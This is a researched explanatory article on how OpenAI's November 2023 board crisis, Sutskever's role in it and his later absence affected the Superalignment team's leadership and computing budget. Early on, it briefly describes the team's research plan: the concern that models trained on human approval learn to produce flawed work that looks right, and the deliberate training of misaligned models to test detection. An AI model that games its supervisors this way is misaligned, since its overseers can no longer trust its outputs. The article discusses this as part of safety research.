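# How OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis affected its Superalignment team

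## The Superalignment team and the five days of November 2023

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Its job was to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years, but it lasted ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who also sat on OpenAI's board, voted with three other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back. By late May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had both resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

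The Superalignment team ended six months after the failed firing of Sam Altman. Whether the firing led to the team's end depends on what happened in between: who led the team, how much computing power it got, whether its members and the management still trusted each other, and who left.

### What the team was for

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. On 5 July 2023, Leike and Sutskever asked in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" They believed that such systems could arrive before 2030 and could lead to human extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. Leike and Sutskever wrote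 about superintelligence instead because they did not know how fast the technology would move and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

Leike and Sutskever were concerned about supervision. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as long as the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who cannot follow a long computer program cannot tell whether it has a hidden flaw, and a model trained on that person's approval learns to write programs that look right. Leike and Sutskever expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than their supervisors, and they said that nobody at OpenAI had a replacement.

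The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. They first needed a training method for tasks that people cannot easily judge, such as having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. They also needed to study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to unsupervised tasks. They would then check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their checks caught them.

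The team aimed to solve "the core technical challenges" within four years, by July 2027. Leike and Sutskever called this goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise success. To succeed, they said, the team would need evidence and arguments strong enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was known for his work on AlexNet, a landmark neural network, and had made superintelligence alignment his main research interest. Leike already ran OpenAI's alignment team, and most of its members followed him into the new one, according to his tweet reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The new team stayed small. Fortune (2024) put it at about 25 people at the end, in a company that had some 770 employees in November 2023.

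Superalignment, which worked on safety for AI systems that did not exist yet, was one of several safety teams at OpenAI. The Safety Systems team dealt with the misuse and failures of models already in public use. The Preparedness team, which OpenAI announced in October 2023, tested the company's newest models for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

### The wording of the 20% pledge

When OpenAI created the team, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is the processor capacity used to train and run AI models. Alignment experiments on large models need a lot of it, as does an AI company's other work, so a research team's share limits what it can try. According to AIwire, Leike wrote on Twitter that the pledged share "is not a small amount".

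The size of OpenAI's compute pledge depends on how one reads it. The company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so if its total had then grown fivefold, the pledged amount would have been 4% of the new total. OpenAI also did not publish a schedule. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its members never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth. The first reading would have given the team four times as much compute as the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team very little before July 2026 and still kept its pledge.

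The founding post pledged the compute to "solving the problem", without specifying which teams would receive it. Leike and Sutskever called the new team OpenAI's chief bet in basic research, but they expected many other teams to contribute. Read literally, the pledge would have let OpenAI count work done elsewhere in the company towards the 20%. The people who spoke to Fortune understood it as a promise to the team, and said the team never got anything close to that amount.

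### The board that could fire the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise the billions it expected to spend on computing and staff, and kept the nonprofit in control of it. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) told investors and employees in writing that the nonprofit's mission came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time.

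The legal mechanism was a chain of ownership, which three law scholars, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, traced from company to company. The nonprofit owned a small entity called OpenAI GP LLC. That entity was the general partner of the for-profit partnership, which is to say the partner with the power to run it, and it was also the manager of the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. Whoever controlled the nonprofit therefore controlled everything below it. Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary and had neither a seat nor a vote on the nonprofit board. (OpenAI has since reorganised. Under the structure that it announced in October 2025, and describes in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation and the business is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission.)

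Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can vote them out, but nobody outside OpenAI's board had that power over its directors. Under the January 2016 bylaws, a majority of the board could add or remove members. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself".

At the start of November 2023, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The other three came from outside the company. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

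Dismissing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so the three outside directors needed one of the three insiders. Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, joined them. As chief scientist, he worked under Altman and depended on him for budget and staff, but as a director he was one of the few people who could remove him. Leike, the team's other co-lead, had no seat on the board.

### From the firing to the return

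The board dismissed Altman on a video call around noon California time on Friday 17 November. In a statement that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. They gave no example. Sutskever had been collecting his own evidence against Altman for about a year. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company.

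Brockman quit the same afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported. Some later accounts put his exit on Saturday, but SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported it on Friday, along with the departures of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry. Mądry, who left in support of Altman, led the Preparedness team, so OpenAI lost the head of one of its safety teams on the first day of the crisis.

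Over the weekend, investors and several OpenAI executives pressed for Altman's return, including Murati, whom the board had just appointed to replace him. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, as the education company DeepLearning.AI recounted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

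Sutskever testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the board also held talks about a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. He said he was "not excited" by the idea. According to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), he also told the court that he had stayed off the internet during those days and knew little of what was happening, including Microsoft's plans. Nadella testified separately that he never got a clear explanation for the firing.

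On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. It was also ready to take in the rest of OpenAI's staff, so they could now credibly threaten to move there. In a letter to the board, employees declared the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they would move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They also wanted two new independent directors. The copy quoted in The New Republic's *The (Open)AI Apocalypse is Here* had 505 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

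With a figure that high, most of the Superalignment team must have signed too. Only 23 people did not sign, fewer than the team's membership of about 25, and nothing suggests that they all came from one team. But the letter was a poor measure of what people thought of Altman, because many signatories held equity in a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion. Aprill and colleagues thought the protest would have meant more without that financial interest.

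Sutskever signed the letter, which called for the entire board, including him, to resign. In a public statement that day, he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and added that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do what he could to reunite it. Of the four directors who had fired Altman, the remaining three, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, held out through Monday.

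The board gave way the next day. On the night of Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new board, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. It was already Wednesday 22 November on the American east coast and in Europe, and most accounts use that date. Altman had been out of the job for about four and a half days.

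The company confirmed the terms a week later, on 29 November, the date Fortune (2023) gives for the formal reinstatement. Altman became chief executive again, and Murati returned to her post as chief technology officer. Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry also returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at this point. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December to conduct it.

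In the message to staff that OpenAI published that day, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. He thanked a long list of managers who he said were ready to run OpenAI without him, including a "Jan", evidently Leike. He also wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that they were still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at the company.

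## Why Sutskever voted to fire Altman, and what his team did

Few people at OpenAI could tell in November 2023 whether the directors had fired Altman for neglecting the Superalignment team, because the board gave no examples of what he had done. If that was the reason, his return was a defeat for the team, but if the directors had other reasons, the team was uninvolved apart from its co-lead, who had chosen to oppose the chief executive. Most of the evidence came out later, through Musk's lawsuit.

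Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's purpose by building a money-making company. Sutskever testified in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 and in court in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026. The court set closing arguments for 14 May. Musk's case depended on promises he said OpenAI had made to him about staying a nonprofit, so a verdict would not settle why the board fired Altman.

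Sutskever had conflicting interests as a witness. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he told the court his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His large stake in OpenAI makes his criticism of Altman more believable, because the criticism could hurt the company. But he had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

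### The memos

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He rejected the word "planning" because removal was not feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. That changed when several directors left in quick succession.

The timing makes it less likely that Sutskever voted on the team's behalf. He had turned against Altman by November 2022, a year before the vote and about eight months before OpenAI created the Superalignment team and made the 20% pledge, so Altman's treatment of the team could not have been the original reason. The team's troubles could have added to his grievances later, but none of the reasons he gave in court, as reported, concerned its budget or research.

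In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever took his concerns to the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that he thought "termination" was the appropriate action. His deposition indicates that he had thought about Altman's removal for a year and compiled the memo after the directors asked for supporting material. It does not support Reuters' report that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board.

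Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman, which probably explains why accounts differ on the length. The Altman memo was 52 pages, while reporters who later reviewed the memos described about seventy pages in total. That would make the Brockman memo about 18 pages, though Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received a copy.

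The memo relied heavily on Murati. Sutskever said that most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from her. Some of the claims had passed through several people. For example, he wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Altman has denied that Y Combinator fired him. Sutskever did not check the story with Lightcap, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he answered that it "didn't occur" to him.

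Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of at least one complaint. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The memo presented this as Altman lying to both men and setting Pachocki against Sutskever. The dispute also concerned Sutskever's own standing at OpenAI, so personal rivalry may have played a part in his vote.

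Murati has since confirmed some of the memo's main charges. In her deposition, which the court heard in May 2026, she said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." Altman rejected this portrayal when he testified and called himself honest and trustworthy.

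### The Deployment Safety Board

The memo's best-documented charge about safety concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal OpenAI body, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed models before release. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of its main language model. According to the memo, Altman told Murati that the model did not need the safety board's approval, citing the general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati checked with Kwon on Slack, and Kwon replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

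Murati gave much the same account under oath. According to Dupré, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth when he said it, she answered "no". An OpenAI representative has called the episode "not a big deal".

By 2025, Sutskever was less sure of the facts than when he wrote the memo. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had never asked Kwon. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. The messages and Murati's testimony are good evidence that Altman gave her a false account of the lawyer's opinion, but they do not establish that OpenAI skipped the review.

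The outside directors already had reasons to take such a charge seriously. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved a range of features in GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, including one that let users train the model further for their own tasks. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee told her about a breach in India, where Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT before finishing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

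These incidents concerned both safety and what Altman told the people who were supposed to oversee him. They all arose over models headed for public release, not over the Superalignment team's research.

### Honesty or safety

Many outsiders first saw the firing as a fight between people at OpenAI who wanted to bring products to market quickly and people who wanted safety research and cautious progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *20th November 2023*, thought that an early report in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel "strongly supports" this theory.

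Hao later interviewed more than 90 current and former employees for a book, and her later account gives more detail about Sutskever. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes it. By mid-2023, she reported, he believed AGI was imminent and was spending half his time on safety, after a career devoted mostly to making AI more capable. He told three directors that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". A former employee also recalled a company meeting at which Sutskever warned that basically everyone at OpenAI would have to switch to safety work within a few years.

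Safety mattered a great deal to Sutskever. But Hao's sources said he complained that Altman's behaviour was both ruining any chance of sound decisions on safety and slowing down research. He is unlikely to have made the second complaint if he mainly wanted OpenAI to go slower.

In testimony reported by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Toner said that there was "no one single cause" for the decision. She said the directors had seen a pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and that Sutskever approaching her was a starting point for the decision.

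In court, Sutskever gave a reason that connects the two accounts. He said that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had made the same point in his memo about one such goal, safe AGI. He argued that nobody can make good decisions about a dangerous technology if the person in charge misleads the people around him. That argument would have applied equally if the Superalignment team had received all the compute it wanted.

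Sutskever was also an unlikely member of a safety faction. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. Weeks later he voted with her to fire Altman. By his own account, he was unhappy about the merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed during the crisis, while the other directors were much more supportive.

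In his memo, Sutskever even faulted Altman for being too soft on Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team before co-founding Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have turned him down outright.

After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Leike, the team's future co-lead, emailed directors that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that the company put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. The directors received this email months before they fired Altman, and it may well have affected their view of him. But neither Toner nor Sutskever named it as a reason for the firing in the testimony that reporters described.

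Sutskever told the court that the Superalignment team was doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", WIRED reported, but he did not give this as his reason for the vote. OpenAI also treated the firing as a matter of trust, acknowledging a "breakdown in trust" when the WilmerHale review ended in March 2024 and the company cleared Altman to stay. That statement deserves limited weight because the investigators gave their findings orally and OpenAI never published a report.

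The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them. Sutskever found this intolerable because he thought AGI was approaching. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the dispute was about the Superalignment team's research.

### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever misjudged how employees would react to the firing. A newspaper article claimed that he had expected them to cheer. He denied this in his deposition, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

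During the crisis, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her remark had some logic, because the nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity, and keeping the company alive was only a means to that end. The employees were appalled. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* shows that they repeated her phrase in their letter criticizing the board. Sutskever also disagreed with Toner. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'".

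Sutskever began pleading with the other directors to reconsider, according to Hao's account, quoted by Slashdot. Brockman's wife, Anna, also appealed to him at the office to put things right. By Monday 20 November he had signed the employee letter. He told the court in 2026 that signing it was a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt, and that without it "the company would be destroyed", Observer reported.

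Sutskever may also have had a financial motive, because his shares would have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed. A lawyer for Musk asked him whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had worried about losing his equity, and Sutskever said he had not. His own lawyer then stopped him from saying what he thought the equity was worth. His vote to fire Altman gives his answer some support, because it put that equity at risk, but he had not foreseen the revolt when he voted.

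Sutskever later criticized how the board had acted. He testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and he told the court that they had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He also said that second-hand knowledge should have been "an invitation for further investigation". But he did not withdraw his view that Altman's conduct had been damaging. His colleagues could not have learned from his public apology in November 2023 that he still held this view. They had not read his memo, and had only seen him help fire the chief executive and regret it three days later.

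### What Leike and the rest of the team did

No public evidence shows that anyone else on the Superalignment team knew of the plan. Sutskever testified that he had probably shown the finished memo to Murati, and had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI, before he sent it to the directors. According to one later press account, "like-minded colleagues" helped him compile the material. Murati is the only one it identifies, so a member of the team could have helped without being named. But he was worried enough about leaks to use disappearing messages, and his surprise at the staff's reaction suggests that he had not asked many people for their views beforehand.

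Leike wrote on Twitter during the crisis that the directors should resign, which was also the main demand of the employee letter. Yet he does not seem to have signed the letter. Fast Company Middle East reports that his name was not among the signatures. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* found neither Leike nor two other members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, on a copy with 702 names, but noted that all three could have signed later.

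The letter's final total does not show how many of the team signed. Gizmodo's figures add up to 739 signatures, eight fewer than The Irish Times reported. By Gizmodo's count, as many as 31 people may not have signed, which is more than the whole team of about 25.

The copy with 702 names is more useful. It lacked 68 of the 770 employees, or about 9%. If the missing names had been spread evenly across the company, about two of the team's 25 members would have been absent, which is close to Gizmodo's three. But an informal public tally of people who had left OpenAI by the autumn of 2024 lists eleven team members and close collaborators who were missing from the copy, including the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. It also lists eight whose names were on the copy, including Sutskever and Pavel Izmailov.

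That tally leaves out everyone who stayed at the company, and the eleven include some policy and governance staff who seem to have been closely connected with the team but may not have belonged to it. Some people may also have signed late only because the shared document for signatures had crashed. Even so, eleven is far more than chance would produce, and a good part of the team probably held back or hesitated.

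Leike's post shows that employees could decline to sign the letter without supporting the board, and they could also sign it without trusting Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although they had supplied most of the evidence against him; Dawn's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten exodus in support of ex-CEO* named them among the signatories at the time. Colleagues also called and messaged people who hesitated, imploring them to sign. Someone on the team could have disliked the firing, distrusted Altman and resented the pressure at the same time, so a missing signature does not show which of these feelings a person had.

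Some alignment researchers backed Altman openly. Voss, an engineer whom OpenAI had recruited in 2019 to work on alignment, wrote on Twitter on 21 November that Altman and Brockman "have my respect as leaders" (Voss, 2023). Voss is not known to have belonged to the Superalignment team.

Colleagues could fairly blame Sutskever for the firing, since he had voted for it and done much to bring it about, but they had no good reason to blame his team. In November 2023, however, the directors were not explaining their decision, so other people offered explanations. Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the crisis, has called the firing a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. An employee who believed this could easily have suspected the whole Superalignment team, because it worked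 on that risk and one of its leaders had voted to fire Altman. The other leader's name was missing from the letter, even though he was publicly calling for the board to go.

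## The loss of Sutskever as director and working co-lead

By the end of November 2023, Sutskever had lost his seat on the board. He had probably also stopped running the Superalignment team, although he remained an OpenAI employee until May 2024.

### What the team had gained from his seat on the board

OpenAI's executives, not the nonprofit board, decided how much compute each research team received, in a budget they revised every quarter. But the directors could question those executives and dismiss the chief executive, so a team with a leader on the board could take complaints past its managers. Sutskever could tell the other directors how the alignment research was going and whether OpenAI was keeping the 20% pledge. The outside directors had trouble getting such information from Altman, as Toner had found when she checked his account of the GPT-4 approvals.

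Sutskever's vote may also have given the team some protection. The outside directors needed only one insider's vote to remove Altman, so Altman had a reason to stay on good terms with Sutskever and to avoid turning down his team's requests. It is unclear how much this mattered. No reported testimony describes Sutskever raising the team's budget with the other directors, or Altman favouring the team because its co-lead had a vote.

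Sutskever's standing among the executives probably helped the team more from week to week than his board seat did. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Brockman has said that the two were "joined at the hip" before the firing, according to WIRED. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites anonymous sources who said that nobody else on the team had enough "political capital" to argue successfully for its compute.

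Sutskever's informal influence came from his record at the company and his friendships there, so he could have kept it after giving up his board seat. He lost it because he had voted to fire Altman and Altman came back. He would now have had to ask for anything the team needed from people he had tried to remove or had criticised in writing to the board.

### The directors who remained and the directors who joined

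The board OpenAI confirmed on 29 November had three members, D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers, instead of the previous six. OpenAI called it "initial", implying that more directors would follow, as the business news site WRAL TechWire noted.

Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats, so no OpenAI employee remained on the board. Management had lost more votes than the Superalignment team had, but Altman still had access to the directors. As chief executive he would report to them, and he told staff that he looked forward to "working closely" with them on governance. Nobody on the Superalignment team had a job that involved regular contact with the board.

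The team also lost two directors who were likely to listen to it, since Toner and McCauley had both learned of lapses in safety reviews. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote that the board's "safety-focused members, rather than Altman," were fired. This is roughly right about Toner and McCauley, although they left under a settlement they had helped to negotiate, and Altman thanked them for it. It fits the other two directors less well, because D'Angelo stayed and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman mainly over his honesty.

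Neither new director was an AI researcher. According to OpenAI, Taylor promised in a message to staff to build a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". Future appointments could include someone who understood alignment research, but when the new board took over, it had no member who could judge from experience whether the team's work was going well or how much compute it needed.

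Microsoft had more say in the choice of directors than the team is known to have had. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. WIRED reported that they vetoed at least two and that one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Microsoft could also follow the board's discussions through its observer seat.

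Leike had written to the directors after the release of GPT-4, and nothing is known to have stopped him from doing so again. But most of the early 2023 board had gone. D'Angelo was the obvious person to approach because he had voted to fire Altman, but he was now one of three directors, and the other two had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They would also have known how the staff had reacted to the last attempt to overrule Altman, and a complaint about the team's budget was unlikely to make them try again.

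The team's ordinary route was through management. Altman told staff that his first priority was to advance the research plan and invest further in "full-stack safety efforts", and that he would work on this with Murati. She had played a part in Sutskever's memo, so the team did not answer only to people who had sided with Altman from the start. But she had also helped to bring Altman back, and she still worked for him.

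### Sutskever's absence from December 2023

In the message announcing his return, Altman called Sutskever "a guiding light of the field", but he left Sutskever's future role under discussion and did not say that Sutskever would keep leading the Superalignment team. Altman also listed managers who were ready to run the company without him, and he included Leike but not Sutskever, who was still chief scientist. The omission may mean little, because Altman had written about Sutskever separately earlier in the message.

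Nine days later, on Friday 8 December, OpenAI had still not officially addressed Sutskever's position. Business Insider's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever has become invisible at the company* reported that day that he had not appeared at the San Francisco offices that week, citing two people familiar with the company. He had also hired his own lawyer. Also on 8 December, OpenAI named the law firm that would investigate Altman's firing. Sutskever had good reason to get legal advice if he expected investigators to question him about his part in it, so hiring a lawyer is weak evidence that he had already decided to leave.

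Other details in the article pointed towards a reconciliation. Another person told Business Insider that Sutskever still appeared in company systems such as Slack, a workplace messaging service. A week earlier, a photo of him smiling with Brockman had been posted on Twitter, and the article quoted a description of it as a "clear signal" that the founders wanted to reconcile. But a Microsoft insider who knew Altman, Brockman and Sutskever doubted that the three could ever work well together again, and thought the relationship between Sutskever and Brockman was especially bad.

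The uncertainty soon became public. Fortune (2023) repeated the report that Sutskever was in limbo, and Musk suggested on Twitter that Sutskever join xAI, Musk's AI company. In early 2024, after Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman was still assuring people that Sutskever worked there, according to Analytics India Magazine.

When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he had apparently stayed away from the office for almost six months. Entrepreneur, citing The New York Times, wrote that nobody had seen him there since the November crisis, and Semafor made the same claim. Fortune (2024) wrote that he had seemingly vanished from public view as well. These articles are weaker evidence than their number suggests because several of them relied on the same few reports, but no account describes him returning to the office.

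### Did he go on leading the team from home?

Sutskever could have kept co-leading the team remotely while absent from the office, and some reports in May 2024 said that he had. Kahn mentioned those reports, but people familiar with the team's work told him that Sutskever had no access to that work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving (23 November). Kahn also wrote that Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's rehiring.

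If Sutskever had directed the team of about 25 people for six months, most of them would almost certainly have noticed him coming to their meetings, commenting on their results or telling them what to work on. Kahn did not say that his sources belonged to the team, but they asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which suggests they were current and former employees.

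Kahn's sources had reason to see things this way, because they thought OpenAI had treated the team badly and an absent co-lead fits that view. One of the half-dozen people he interviewed disagreed with the others about when the team's compute problems began, so they were not simply repeating an agreed version. Kahn reported no disagreement about Sutskever's absence.

Sutskever and Leike may have talked privately about research, and Leike may have taken his advice, without the sources knowing. The two of them know best what happened. OpenAI could also check what Sutskever's account had access to, but the company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sutskever testified for about an hour in May 2026, but WIRED's account of the testimony does not cover his work for the team during those months.

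Sutskever's Slack account also does not prove that he was still involved. It could have let him read company-wide messages without giving him access to the team's own channels, code or experimental results, or OpenAI could have restricted it after December. In May 2024, Samuel's *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded* still described Sutskever and Leike as the team's leaders, but Sutskever could have kept the title without doing the work.

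Kahn's account is more believable because it comes from people who could observe the team directly and is consistent with everything known about Sutskever's absence. He may have given Leike informal advice, but he probably did not lead the team in practice after the crisis.

Why he stayed away is less clear. OpenAI may have shut him out, or he may have kept his distance while he and Altman negotiated over his role. He may also have found it too painful to go back. According to WIRED, a lawyer for OpenAI said at the trial that Sutskever, Altman and Brockman had tried to repair their relationship, but Sutskever had been estranged from the other two since the firing. A lawyer's remark is not sworn testimony, and this one leaves out who made the attempts and why they failed. Still, the remark makes it less likely that Sutskever had simply lost interest in OpenAI. He told the court that he had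 "felt a great deal of ownership" of the company and had put his life into it.

Windows Central, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that after Sutskever resigned, some executives feared OpenAI could collapse without him and offered him a new deal to return. An OpenAI source disputed the story. If the report is correct, the people running OpenAI still valued him as a scientist, and the estrangement was personal.

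### Leike in charge alone

Leike could run the research without Sutskever. According to VentureBeat, he joined OpenAI in early 2021 and wrote at the time that he looked forward to building on its work aligning the language model GPT-3 with human preferences. By December 2022 he had written on his blog that he was "optimistic about our alignment approach". The researchers who had followed him from OpenAI's earlier alignment team were used to working for him. Sutskever had never managed the team full-time, because he was also responsible for research across the company.

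After publicly calling for the old directors to resign, Leike also seemed to outsiders to be in good standing with management. If the executives held Sutskever's vote against the team, they had little reason to hold it against Leike personally.

OpenAI did not say publicly whom Leike reported to, but it was most likely Bob McGrew, the vice president of research. Kahn's sources said that it was McGrew who told the team when its requests for extra compute had failed, and that Murati and others took part in those decisions. If Leike did report to McGrew, there was at least one executive between him and Altman, and perhaps two. Sutskever had been able to go to Altman directly, as a co-founder and fellow director.

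Within his budget, Leike seems to have been free to choose what the team studied. The team kept running experiments after the crisis, and a source told Kahn that a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas, which suggests that it still set its own research agenda. Leike could not approve the hardware those ideas needed. He and Sutskever had announced the 20% pledge, but he had no power to make OpenAI keep it. He could only ask the executives, write to a board on which he had no vote, or threaten to leave.

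Semafor reported that after the crisis Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research, took over the responsibilities of Sutskever's other job, chief scientist. Fortune (2024) reported that he was given the title in May 2024. Pachocki's loyalty to Altman in November does not show that he was against alignment research. But the chief scientist's influence now belonged to someone who did not lead the Superalignment team and was responsible for research across the company.

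No report names anyone who took Sutskever's place as co-lead. From late November, Leike had to both manage the research and argue for it with the executives. OpenAI had not announced anyone who could take over the team if he left.

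## The team's requests for computing power after the crisis

By May 2024, Leike was saying publicly that the Superalignment team had been short of compute for months. OpenAI's researchers could get compute through a regular budget or by special request, and executives controlled both.

### How OpenAI divided its compute

Most of the compute came from graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. OpenAI gave each team a budget of GPU capacity and reassessed it every quarter. The budget limited the number and size of the experiments a team could run that quarter.

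Researchers sometimes had new ideas halfway through a quarter, so OpenAI also let them request extra capacity, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings. Murati and other executives decided on the Superalignment team's requests, and Bob McGrew told the team the answer. According to Kahn's sources, the answer was routinely no. Neither Murati nor McGrew responded to Kahn's questions.

Kahn did not report what reasons McGrew gave. The executives may have had no spare chips, thought another team's project was more urgent, or resented Sutskever's vote. The team would have received the same refusal in each case, so its members may not have known the reason.

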